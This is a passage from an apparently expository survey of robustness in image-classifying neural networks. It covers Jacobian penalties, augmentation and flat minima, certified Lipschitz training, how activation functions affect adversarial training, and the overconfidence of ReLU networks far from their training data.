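$$\|J\|_F^2 = C\;\mathbb{E}\,\|v^\top J\|^2,$$

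where $C$ is the number of classes. In the triangle of the worked example, $v = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ gives $\|v^\top J\|^2 = 4\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta$. The average over all angles is $2.5$, and multiplying by two classes gives the correct value of $5$. A single random vector per image was enough in practice. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual for a small MNIST network and up to twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

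On MNIST, the Jacobian penalty reduced the Jacobian norm from about 33 to about 1. Weight decay reduced it to 4.6, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced it only to 21.5. The network with the Jacobian penalty was also the most robust to random pixel noise.

The Jacobian penalty helped much less when the dataset changed. Hoffman and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. Although the penalty had made the networks about 30 times flatter around their training data, accuracy on USPS was 81.3% with it and 80.4% without any penalty, a difference within the margin of error. Weight decay gave 83.3%.

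Networks trained with the Jacobian penalty resisted attacks better than adversarially trained networks, but the comparison was unfair to adversarial training, which used a single-step attack that changed pixels by at most $0.01$ on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the test attacks took many steps and could change pixels by up to $32/255 \approx 0.125$, more than twelve times as much.

Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, refine the penalty by applying it only to the longest row of the Jacobian, which belongs to the output that reacts most strongly to the input. In the triangle, that output is $z_A$, whose row has length $2$. They report better generalization in image classification than with the penalty of Hoffman and colleagues.

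### Noise, fog and other corruptions

Corruption benchmarks test changes that an engineer might not have anticipated, such as noise, blur, fog and altered contrast. A corruption that changes an image by a small amount $c$ changes the output by about $Jc$. The penalty keeps this change small if $c$ lies in directions that the augmentation also uses, so augmentation should help against those corruptions, but the penalty does not constrain $J$ in other directions.

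We can write any image as a sum of waves, where low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies carry fine detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin and colleagues (2019) found that training on Gaussian noise made networks more robust to high-frequency corruptions, such as other kinds of noise, but less robust to low-frequency ones, such as fog and changes in contrast. Adversarial training had the same effect.

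A likely explanation is that Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, while most of the variance in natural images is at low frequencies. The noise obscures fine detail first, so a network that trains on noisy images has to rely more on broad areas of light and dark. Fog and changes in contrast alter those areas.

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun and colleagues (2021) found that augmentation helped most on corruptions that resembled it. Several augmentations that had done well on the standard benchmark performed much worse on new corruptions they assembled that differed from those in the benchmark.

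Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, compared five augmentation methods on standard benchmarks, using corrupted images and projected gradient descent attacks. AugMix blends several altered versions of an image, while PixMix blends the image with other pictures, such as fractals. RandAugment applies transformations from a fixed list, and DeepAugment and StyleAug use neural networks to change an image's appearance. The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10.

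| Augmentation | Corrupted images | Attack with limited total length | Attack with a limit per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 77.7% | 98.5% |
| AugMix | 15.2% | 70.7% | 99.6% |
| RandAugment | 19.7% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| PixMix | 10.6% | 65.2% | 99.5% |
| DeepAugment | 31.9% | 91.1% | 100.0% |
| StyleAug | 30.5% | 91.1% | 100.0% |

PixMix reduced errors on corrupted images by about two thirds. It also reduced errors under attacks that limited the total length of the change to an image, though Yoo and Yoon did not confirm this with stronger attacks. When the limit applied to each pixel separately, every network failed on almost all images. Better average performance on corruptions therefore doesn't imply worst-case robustness.

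Yoo and Yoon also tested the dissimilar corruptions from Mintun and colleagues, but these results are hard to use. With PixMix, the error rate on CIFAR-100 was 35.1% for the standard corruptions and 4.8% for the dissimilar ones. A network of this size would not normally reach an error rate that low even on clean CIFAR-100 test images.

### Do augmentations work by finding flat minima?

Yoo and Yoon propose a general explanation for these gains. A small change to the weights usually affects the output for a given image in the same way as some small change to the image. If augmentation keeps the loss low throughout a ball around every training image, the loss should therefore stay low when the weights change slightly. The network is then at a flat minimum, which they connect to a better bound on the error under distribution shift.

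If the ball around each image has radius $\gamma$, the loss stays low for weight changes of size up to about

$$\gamma\;\frac{\sigma_{\min}}{\sigma_{\max}},$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the input-output Jacobian over the training images and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of the Jacobian with respect to the weights. This creates a problem for the explanation. If the function becomes flatter around its data while its sensitivity to the weights stays the same, $\sigma_{\min}$ shrinks and the guarantee gets weaker.

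The theory also assumes that augmentation can produce every point in the ball, but shifts and flips cover only a few directions. Yoo and Yoon test the assumption by measuring how many altered copies lie close to the original. However, nearby copies can still all lie in the same few directions.

Their measurements do not predict the size of the gains well either. The table compares the share of copies near the original (within a distance of 0.1 for CIFAR-100 and 40 for ImageNet) with the change in the error rate on corrupted images, in percentage points.

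| Augmentation | CIFAR-100 copies near the original | Change in CIFAR-100 error | ImageNet copies near the original | Change in ImageNet error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 2.02% | −16.4 | 1.13% | −0.03 |
| RandAugment | 0.61% | −12.5 | 0.34% | −2.5 |
| PixMix | 0.12% | −23.9 | 0.54% | −7.9 |
| DeepAugment | 0% | +3.3 | 1.10% | −12.7 |
| StyleAug | 0% | +11.9 | 0.01% | +6.2 |

Two results support the theory. Methods that produce no nearby copies made the networks worse on CIFAR-100, and DeepAugment helped only on ImageNet, where it produces many nearby copies. But PixMix gave the largest gain on CIFAR-100 while producing few nearby copies. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment produced almost the same share of nearby copies, yet AugMix had practically no effect and DeepAugment had the largest effect.

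The link between flatness and robustness is also inconsistent. Yoo and Yoon measured flatness in three ways on CIFAR-10. DeepAugment slightly increased the error on corrupted images, yet it led to the flattest minimum of all by one measure and to a sharper minimum than training without augmentation by another.

The resemblance between augmented and test images explains some results better. StyleAug had the highest accuracy on PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, with 83.7% compared with 79.8% without augmentation. This makes sense because StyleAug changes an image's style, even though it produces almost no copies near the original. But resemblance doesn't explain every result, since StyleAug lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 64.5% on OfficeHome, which also tests for changes of visual domain.

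### Generated images and the robustness record

Adversarial training does not have the problem of unused directions, because the attack searches all of them for the worst one. For a small radius $\epsilon$, the highest loss in the ball around an image is about

$$L(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|.$$

This penalizes the full gradient of the loss, including its off-manifold part. But the penalty can be applied only around the training images, so the robustness may not carry over to new ones. Image generators can supply more training images, so that the network is trained to be robust in more places.

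The best robustness result on CIFAR-10 listed in *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who used 300 million images from a diffusion model, or 6,000 for every real training image. Their network correctly classifies about 74% of test images under attacks that can change each pixel by up to 8/255.

Scaling up the current method with more generated data is unlikely to close the remaining gap with a feasible amount of computation. The record network needed more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a curve to their results, and it levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. Reaching this level would take around $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times as many. This long extrapolation is uncertain, and a better training method could change it.

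The figure of 74% is also only as reliable as the attacks behind it, since a stronger attack might find more errors. Certified training provides a guarantee instead. It limits the network's Lipschitz constant $K$, the largest factor by which the logits can change relative to the input. The lead of one class over another can then change by at most $\sqrt2\,K$ per unit of distance, so the predicted class cannot change within a distance of

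$$\frac{z_y - \max_{j\neq y} z_j}{\sqrt2\,K},$$

where $y$ is the predicted class.

In the three-unit network, the largest spectral norm in any linear region is $2.618$. At $(0.5, 0.25)$, where class A leads by $0.75$, this guarantees that the decision boundary is at least $0.75/(1.414 \times 2.618) \approx 0.20$ away. The true distance is $0.335$. Finding this maximum exactly is difficult for large networks, and multiplying the spectral norms of the layers gives only an upper bound. Here the bound is $3.99$, which reduces the guaranteed distance to $0.13$.

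An ordinary network can give its top class a large lead over the runner-up and still be fragile. Brau and colleagues give the example of a ResNet-56 whose lead on a CIFAR-10 image falls from $10.2$ to zero within a distance of about $0.07$. For a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the prediction on the same image is guaranteed not to change within a distance of about $0.24$. The guarantee covers only stability, so a confident mistake can also be certified.

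Training on generated images also raises certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a network is both correct and provably stable, by up to 8 percentage points. Each added image helps less as the dataset grows. In one set of experiments on CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points, so a gain of 20 points would require 16 times as many images.

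## Do ReLU activations make networks more robust?

ReLU networks are more robust than the alternatives in some comparisons and less robust in others. After ordinary training, they were less sensitive to small random changes than networks with HardSigmoid, an activation function that levels off on both sides. After adversarial training, networks with some smooth activation functions withstand attacks better than ReLU networks, while networks with others do worse. In networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant, ReLU tends to make the function flatter than necessary, which weakens the robustness guarantee.

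### ReLU compared with HardSigmoid

Novak and colleagues used five activation functions in their large sweep:

| Activation | Formula | Where its slope is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(x, 0)$ | $x > 0$ |
| ReLU6 | $\min(\max(x, 0), 6)$ | $0 < x < 6$ |
| Tanh | $(e^x - e^{-x})/(e^x + e^{-x})$ | only at $x = 0$, smaller elsewhere |
| HardTanh | $\min(\max(x, -1), 1)$ | $-1 < x < 1$ |
| HardSigmoid | $\min(\max(x + 0.5, 0), 1)$ | $-0.5 < x < 0.5$ |

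In a published paired comparison of CIFAR-10 networks with perfect training accuracy, ReLU networks had smaller generalization gaps than HardSigmoid networks. They also tended to have lower Jacobian norms and fewer transitions.

Novak and colleagues note that this is counterintuitive. A HardSigmoid unit's output stays between 0 and 1, while a ReLU unit's can grow without limit, so we might expect the HardSigmoid network to be less sensitive to changes in the input.

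The result doesn't show whether ReLU also beats Tanh or ReLU6, and it covers only the settings in which a HardSigmoid network fit the data. The transition counts favor ReLU partly by definition, because a HardSigmoid unit changes slope at two points and a ReLU unit at only one. By Hanin and Rolnick's formula, a random network with two such points per unit has about twice as many boundaries along a line as one with a single point per unit.

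### Can the on-off gates explain the difference?

With $D_l$ for the diagonal matrix of the units' slopes in layer $l$, the logit Jacobian of a network with $L$ weight matrices is

$$J = W_L\, D_{L-1}\, W_{L-1} \cdots D_1\, W_1.$$

For ReLU and HardSigmoid, these slopes act as gates, where a slope of 1 lets a change through and a slope of 0 blocks it. A ReLU gate is open whenever the unit's weighted sum is positive, but a HardSigmoid gate is open only when the sum is within $0.5$ of zero.

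With the same weights, a HardSigmoid network is therefore often flatter than a ReLU network. At the point $(1, 0.8)$, the units in the worked example have weighted sums of $1$, $0.8$ and $0.8$. All three gates are open with ReLU, and the squared Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian is $7$, whereas HardSigmoid closes all three gates and makes the Jacobian zero.

We can also compare the networks before training. Novak and colleagues drew the initial weights of both networks with variance $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the layer. In a wide network, each layer then multiplies the squared norm of the Jacobian by about twice the share of open gates. Half of the ReLU gates are open, so the factor is 1. In the deeper layers of a HardSigmoid network, about 41% are open, so the factor is $0.82$. After ten layers, the norm of the HardSigmoid network's Jacobian is about $0.37$ times that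 of the ReLU network.

Based on the gates alone, we would therefore expect the opposite of the experimental results. The difference must come from the trained weights or from softmax. Several explanations are possible, but all are conjectures.

ReLU networks may have lower softmax Jacobian norms because they become confident more easily. If we raise every weight in a five-layer network without biases by 10%, the logits of a ReLU network grow by 61%, since $1.1^5 = 1.61$. The largest logit a HardSigmoid network can produce grows by only 10%, because its hidden units cannot exceed 1. More confident outputs would lower the softmax Jacobian norm even if the logits were no flatter. The ReLU networks' higher test accuracy could also lower it. Comparing the logit Jacobians of the same pairs of networks would help test these explanations, but the published comparison uses only the softmax version.

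Another possibility is that HardSigmoid networks need more extreme weights. Where an activation function is flat, it blocks the gradient that training uses to adjust earlier layers. ReLU is flat only for negative inputs, but HardSigmoid is flat for both very negative and very positive ones. If the early layers learn less as a result, the later ones may need more extreme weights to compensate.

The initial weights could also matter, since some networks in the sweep started with weights four or eight times the usual size. Scaling up the weights of a ReLU network without biases enlarges the logits but doesn't change the predicted classes. But a HardSigmoid unit with a single input and weight $w$ rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of $1/w$, so a large initial weight makes it a steep step, which may remain after training in some units.

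### The argument that networks are too linear

An influential early argument blames adversarial examples on the near-linear behavior of units such as ReLU. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start with a single weighted sum $w \cdot x$. An attacker who can change each of the $n$ inputs by at most $\epsilon$ does best by moving every input in the direction of its weight's sign. If the weights have an average size of $m$, the sum changes by

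$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n.$$

The change to each input stays tiny, but the total change grows in proportion to the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, weights of size $0.01$ and a limit of $8/255$ on the change to each value, the sum changes by $0.96$. If the attacker chose the signs at random, the sum would typically change by only $0.017$.

Goodfellow and colleagues then suggest that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. This led them to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the input in a single step:

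$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

They tested it on MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.25$. A maxout network is piecewise linear, like a ReLU network, but each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Each unit of a radial basis function (RBF) network responds only to inputs close to a particular point.

| Model | Error rate under attack | Average confidence in the errors |
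|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax classifier | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The RBF network was still wrong on more than half of the images, but its confidence in those wrong answers was close to zero. But RBF networks generalize poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried deeper versions, and the ones that resisted the attack had high training error. They conclude that models that are easy to train are also easy to attack.

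This argument is compatible with the comparison between ReLU and HardSigmoid. Goodfellow and colleagues note that engineers also tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly in the range where the units are nearly linear, so their argument gives no reason to expect a saturating activation function to make an ordinary network more robust.

Later measurements contradicted the assumption that a network is linear between an image and its adversarial example. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed an algorithm that finds every linear piece of a ReLU network along a line. It passes the line through the network one layer at a time and splits it wherever a unit switches on or off. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the line from an image to its FGSM example crossed many linear regions, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction did.

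Because neighboring regions can have nearly the same slope, Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the rest of the line. They differed by more than 250% on average, so a linear approximation at the image describes the network poorly even over this short distance.

They also found that adversarially trained networks had up to five times fewer linear pieces when measured along the same lines. If linearity itself caused the vulnerability, we would expect these networks to have more linear pieces than ordinary ones. The researchers could not determine whether having fewer pieces makes a network more robust or is a side effect of robustness.

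The calculation for a single weighted sum remains correct, and it shows that even a simple function can have adversarial examples. But a linear function is fragile only if its slope is steep relative to the correct class's lead over the other classes. The one-step attack can also succeed without a constant gradient if the initial gradient points roughly toward an error.

### Smooth activation functions in adversarial training

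Adversarial training uses gradients twice, first to find a damaging change to the input and then to update the weights. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a small change to the input or the weights can change these gradients abruptly. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) argued in *Smooth Adversarial Training* that these abrupt changes make adversarial training less effective.

To test this, they kept ReLU for computing the network's outputs but replaced its slope with a smooth one when computing gradients. The replacement was the slope of parametric softplus,

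$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1 + e^{\alpha x}), \qquad \text{with slope } \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha x}},$$

with $\alpha = 10$. They trained a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, on ImageNet. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under a projected gradient descent attack with 200 steps and changes of up to 4/255 per pixel.

| Where they used the smooth slope | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
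|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Finding the attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Updating the weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

All four are ReLU networks when they classify an image, so at least part of ReLU's disadvantage comes from how it affects training rather than from the kind of function it produces. Doubling the amount of ordinary adversarial training did not fix the problem, since it raised ordinary accuracy by 2.6 percentage points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8.

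Using smooth activation functions throughout helped more. Parametric softplus reached a robust accuracy of 38.7%, and SiLU, the function $x/(1 + e^{-x})$, also known as Swish, reached 42.3%. A ReLU network three times as deep reached 39.4%.

Unlike ReLU, SiLU gives nonzero outputs for negative inputs. To separate this effect from that of smoothness, Xie and colleagues designed a smooth function that is zero for all negative inputs, like ReLU. It reached 40.3%, so most of the gain does not depend on these nonzero outputs.

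They also tested the effect of a kink in ELU, which equals $x$ for positive inputs and $a(e^x - 1)$ for negative ones. Its slope is continuous at zero only if $a = 1$. Raising $a$ from 1 to 2 lowered robust accuracy from 41.1% to 33.2%. In a version of ELU that stays smooth for every $a$, the same change lowered robust accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points.

Gradient masking probably doesn't explain these gains. ReLU's uneven gradients can weaken attacks on a network and make it look more robust than it is. But when Xie and colleagues used the smoother slope in a single-step attack on an adversarially trained ReLU network, its accuracy fell only slightly, from 48.7% to 48.0%.

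On CIFAR-10, the advantage was less consistent, and not every smooth activation improved robustness over ReLU. In tests with AutoAttack on a ResNet-18, softplus improved robust accuracy by 2.3 percentage points over ReLU and GELU improved it by 0.7, but SiLU and ELU did significantly worse than ReLU. Their training error was also higher, by 4.1 and 10.6 percentage points, so these networks had trouble fitting the training data.

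### How sharply should an activation function bend?

In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) propose that robustness depends on how sharply the activation function bends. They measure this by the largest absolute value of the function's second derivative, which is the fastest rate at which its slope changes.

They varied this value using a family of functions from an earlier paper, *RCR-AF* (2025), which had reported better robustness under AutoAttack than with ReLU, GELU or Swish. The family starts with parametric softplus. Taking its derivative and multiplying by $x$ gives a form of Swish, and repeating the operation gives a third function. All three bend most sharply at zero:

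| Function | Maximum second derivative |
|---|---|
| $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1 + e^{\alpha x})$ | $\alpha/4$ |
| $x/(1 + e^{-\alpha x})$ | $\alpha/2$ |
| Third function | $\alpha$ |

We can place the common activation functions on the same scale. Standard Swish has $\alpha = 1$, so its value is $0.5$. GELU is $x\,\Phi(x)$. Differentiating twice, with $\varphi$ for the standard normal density, gives

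$$(2 - x^2)\,\varphi(x),$$

which is largest at zero, where it equals $2/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.80$. The slope of ReLU jumps at a single point, so it has no finite maximum. ReLU is the limit of parametric softplus as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, which puts it at the far end of the scale.

Yu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and the wider WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, using three variants of adversarial training. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, allowing changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. In each case, robust accuracy rose with the activation function's maximum second derivative, was highest when that maximum was between about 4 and 10, and then fell. The curves for the three activation functions nearly coincided where the maximum was below 15.

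The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For their own family, they set the maximum second derivative to 7.

| Activation | Maximum second derivative | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| ELU | 1 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| Softplus, $\alpha = 28$ | 7 | 86.65% | 54.57% |
| Swish, $\alpha = 14$ | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |
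| Third function, $\alpha = 7$ | 7 | 86.08% | 54.49% |
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |

The cleanest comparison is between the two versions of Swish, which differ only in $\alpha$. The sharper one's robust accuracy is 6.7 percentage points higher. But among the gentler functions, the maximum second derivative doesn't predict which are more robust. ELU bends more sharply than GELU and Swish, yet is the least robust of the three.

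Yu and colleagues trained each setting only once, so the small differences between their three functions could be due to chance. The comparison with ReLU is also somewhat uneven, because the researchers could tune $\alpha$ and ReLU has no similar parameter. But the rise and fall appears across many settings, so the whole pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

Their explanation for the lower end of the range is less convincing. They argue that functions that bend too gently limit what the network can express. However, for softplus and Swish alike,

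$$\sigma_\alpha(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\sigma_1(\alpha x).$$

We can convert a network that uses Swish with $\alpha = 14$ into one that uses standard Swish, without changing the function it computes, by multiplying the weights and biases going into each unit by 14 and dividing the weights coming out of it by 14. The two kinds of network can therefore represent the same functions. The gentler bend of standard Swish can only be a handicap if training doesn't make the weights large enough to compensate, for example because of weight decay or the initial weights.

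For the upper end, Yu and colleagues point to the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. In a network with one hidden layer and squared loss, the curvature along the weight from input $x_j$ to a unit includes the term

$$(f - y)\,v\,\sigma''(z)\,x_j^2.$$

Here $f - y$ is the network's error, $v$ is the unit's output weight, and $z$ is its weighted sum. A sharper bend can make this term larger when the error is large, as it often is in adversarial training. Large curvature means a sharp minimum, which earlier work associates with worse robustness on new images.

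The measured curvature was lowest when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10, which was also the best range for robustness. But the measurements were on networks with ordinary training, so they are only indirect evidence about adversarial training.

### When ReLU makes a network too flat

The usual way to build a network with a known Lipschitz constant is to limit the spectral norm of every weight matrix to 1. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

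However, closed gates also shrink the gradient. Suppose the weight matrices preserve length and half the gates in each layer are closed. The squared length of a typical gradient then halves at every layer, and after ten layers the gradient is only $1/32$ as long as the bound allows. An ordinary network could make up for this with larger weights, but here the limit on the spectral norm prevents it.

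Such a network is very insensitive to changes in its input, but this doesn't improve the robustness guarantee, which depends on the top class's lead over the other classes. If the logits barely change from one image to another, the leads are small, and so is the guaranteed distance.

Brau and colleagues describe an alternative called GroupSort, which divides the units of a layer into groups and sorts the values in each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the gradient's length. For example, consider computing the absolute value of $x$ with two units. With input weights $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, the weighted sums are $x/\sqrt2$ and $-x/\sqrt2$. Sorting them in descending order gives $|x|/\sqrt2$ and $-|x|/\sqrt2$, and output weights $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$ produce exactly $|x|$. With ReLU units and output weights $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$, the result is only $|x|/2$. Both weight matrices already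 have a spectral norm of 1, so we cannot scale the result up without exceeding that norm.

Residual connections remove this limitation. One of the layers that Brau and colleagues review computes

$$x - \frac{2}{\|\theta\|^2}\,\theta^\top \max(\theta x + b,\, 0)$$

and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for any weights $\theta$ and biases $b$. With a single input, $\theta = -1$ and $b = 0$, it becomes $x + 2\max(-x, 0) = |x|$. More generally, residual ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any function with the same limit and a single output. Whether this also holds for several outputs, as a classifier needs, is unknown.

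### Changing what the units learn

A different activation function can also change which features a network learns. In the clustered data studied by Frei and colleagues, a robust ReLU network exists, but gradient flow finds a fragile one. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, propose fixing this with a polynomial version of ReLU. A unit with weights $w$ computes

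$$\frac{\max(w \cdot x,\, 0)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}.$$

With $p = 1$ this is an ordinary ReLU unit. For an input of length one, the output equals a ReLU unit's output multiplied by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between $w$ and $x$. With $p = 3$ and an angle of 60°, the output is a quarter of the ReLU unit's, so the unit responds mainly to inputs that point in nearly the same direction as its weights.

This matters early in training, when the weights are still small and mainly change direction. Training points from a unit's own class pull its weights toward them. With $p = 1$, all the points that activate the unit pull equally hard, so the unit turns toward the average of several clusters. With $p = 3$, the pull is proportional to $\cos^2$ of the angle between the weights and the point. If the cosines for two cluster centers are $0.6$ and $0.3$, the closer center pulls four times as hard, and the unit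 tends to turn toward that cluster alone.

Suppose there are ten clusters with perpendicular centers $\mu_k$ of length one, six in the positive class and four in the negative class. Min and Vidal compare a classifier based on averages with one that has a separate term for each cluster:

$$F(x) = \max\!\Big(\sum_{k \in +}\mu_k\cdot x,\,0\Big) - \max\!\Big(\sum_{k \in -}\mu_k\cdot x,\,0\Big),$$
$$F^{(p)}(x) = \sum_{k \in +}\max(\mu_k\cdot x,\,0)^p - \sum_{k \in -}\max(\mu_k\cdot x,\,0)^p.$$

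At a positive center, $F$ and $F^{(p)}$ both output 1. An attacker moves the input a distance of $0.4$, equally away from every positive center and toward every negative one. This changes each product $\mu_k \cdot x$ by $0.126$. The output of $F$ falls to $-0.27$, which reverses the prediction. With $p = 3$, the output of $F^{(p)}$ falls only to $0.66$, because cubing makes the many small contributions negligible.

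As in the earlier calculation for averaged features, $F$ fails at a distance of about $1/\sqrt K$ for $K$ clusters, or $0.32$ here. For $p \ge 2$, $F^{(p)}$ withstands any step of up to about $0.71$, which is half the distance between two centers. These results hold when the clusters are tight enough relative to the number of input dimensions.

Min and Vidal prove these properties for the two formulas, but they only conjecture that training leads to those formulas. Their proof about training covers the early phase on a simplified dataset that contains only the cluster centers. In an experiment with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions and very small initial weights, trained networks came close to $F$ with $p = 1$ and to $F^{(p)}$ with $p = 3$.

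They also trained two-layer networks to tell whether an MNIST digit is even or odd. Networks with larger $p$ withstood stronger attacks and were slightly more accurate on unaltered images. But the units did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement. The results come from small networks, including one trained on features from a larger image classifier, and do not show whether the method works in deep networks.

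### Which claims are compatible?

ReLU can make a network less sensitive than HardSigmoid does and still be a poor choice for adversarial training. Novak and colleagues compared ReLU with HardSigmoid, which has two kinks and levels off on both sides. They measured the network's average response to tiny random changes to the input after ordinary training. Xie and colleagues measured accuracy under attack after adversarial training, and compared ReLU with softplus and SiLU, which have no kinks and keep rising for positive inputs.

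Results on smooth activation functions differ between datasets. SiLU was the best function that Xie and colleagues tested on ImageNet, but it did worse than ReLU on CIFAR-10, both in their experiments and in those of Yu and colleagues. The maximum second derivative doesn't explain this difference. Parametric softplus with $\alpha = 10$ has a maximum second derivative of $2.5$, which is closer to the recommended range of 4 to 10 than SiLU's $0.5$, yet it was less robust than SiLU on ImageNet. The recommended range may therefore be specific to the CIFAR datasets and the training methods used on them.

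*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) reports that ReLU was the best of eleven activation functions in an adversarially trained ResNet-18. But it tested robustness only with FGSM, a single-step attack that can miss many errors. For example, the SiLU network's robust accuracy on ImageNet was 48.7% after five attack steps but 42.3% after 200. The ranking could change under a stronger attack.

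## How do networks behave far from the training data?

Far from its training data, a ReLU network can be wrong with nearly 100% confidence while barely responding to small changes in the input. Such confidence is very hard to avoid for inputs many times larger in magnitude than the training examples. For unfamiliar inputs of ordinary magnitude, confidence usually falls but often remains too high.

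An input can be far from the training data in different ways. An image of random pixels has ordinary pixel values but resembles no photograph. Multiplying an image's pixel values by 1,000 puts them far outside the range of any ordinary photograph. A photograph of a house number is a normal image, but its subject is unlike those in a training set of animals and vehicles.

A network can also be stable without being suitably confident or correct. Suppose one network labels every noise image a cat with 99.9% confidence, and another gives each of ten classes a probability of 10%. Both are very stable, but only the second network's confidence is suitable, and neither can be correct because noise belongs to no class.

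### Why confidence approaches 100%

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that if we scale up almost any input far enough, a ReLU network becomes almost certain of one class. Write the logits in each linear region as $Vx + a$, where row $v_k$ of the matrix $V$ belongs to class $k$. The theorem assumes that no region's matrix has two identical rows. For almost every input $x$, there is then a class $k$ with

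$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1.$$

The proof follows the ray $\alpha x$ outward from the origin:

1. The ray eventually stays in one linear region. With a fixed on-off pattern, each unit confines the input to one side of a flat boundary. A region is an intersection of such sides and is therefore convex, which means that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The ray cannot leave a region and return to it later. Since the number of regions is finite, the ray must enter a last one.
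2. In the last region, one logit grows fastest. The logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$. Two classes grow at the same rate only if $(v_k - v_j)\cdot x = 0$. Because the rows differ, this holds only for inputs on a flat surface with no volume, and there are finitely many such surfaces. For all other inputs, a single class $k$ has the largest value of $v_k \cdot x$.
3. The lead of this class grows without limit. Its probability is

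$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j\neq k} e^{-\alpha (v_k - v_j)\cdot x \,-\, (a_k - a_j)}},$$

and every term in the sum goes to zero as $\alpha$ grows.

In the three-unit network from the worked example, the ray through $(0.5, 0.25)$ enters its last region, where all three units are on, at $\alpha = 4/3$. From there, the lead of class B over class A is $0.75\alpha - 2$.

| Point | Predicted class | Logit gap | Confidence | $p_A p_B$ | Length of $\nabla p_A$ |
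|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.5, 0.25)$ | A | 0.75 | 0.679 | 0.218 | 0.488 |
| $(1.33, 0.67)$ | tie | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.750 |
| $(2.67, 1.33)$ | B | 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.315 |
| $(8, 4)$ | B | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.00014 |

Between the last two points, the slope of the logits stays the same, but the slope factor $p_A p_B$ falls from $0.105$ to $0.000045$, so the probabilities become about 2,300 times less sensitive to the input. This stability is not evidence that class B is correct at $(8, 4)$. The network predicts B there only because B's logit grows faster than A's in the last region, and it predicted A at the point where the ray passed closest to our example data point.

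The same network also shows why the theorem's assumption is necessary. If both inputs are negative, all three units are off and both logits are zero, so the two rows are identical and the confidence stays at 50% however far we go. Hein and colleagues consider the assumption very weak for normally trained networks.

Temperature scaling does not solve the problem, because the gap between the rescaled logits still grows without limit. Rejecting low-confidence predictions does not help either, because the network's predictions far from the training data have high confidence.

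### Random ellipses and distance from the origin

Novak and colleagues found networks more sensitive along random ellipses than near training images. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns growing distance from the origin. The points on those ellipses are about as far from the origin as the digits are, and are unfamiliar because of their direction.

Because those networks had no biases, making a random ellipse ten times as large would multiply every logit by ten but leave the logit Jacobian unchanged. With two classes, a logit gap of 2 would become a gap of 20, and the slope factor would fall from $0.105$ to about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. The number of transitions would stay the same, because each linear region is a cone, but the path would be ten times as long, so the density of transitions would fall to a tenth. By both measures, the network would be less sensitive on the larger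 ellipse, but it would be no more reliable there.

### Confidence in noise and unfamiliar images

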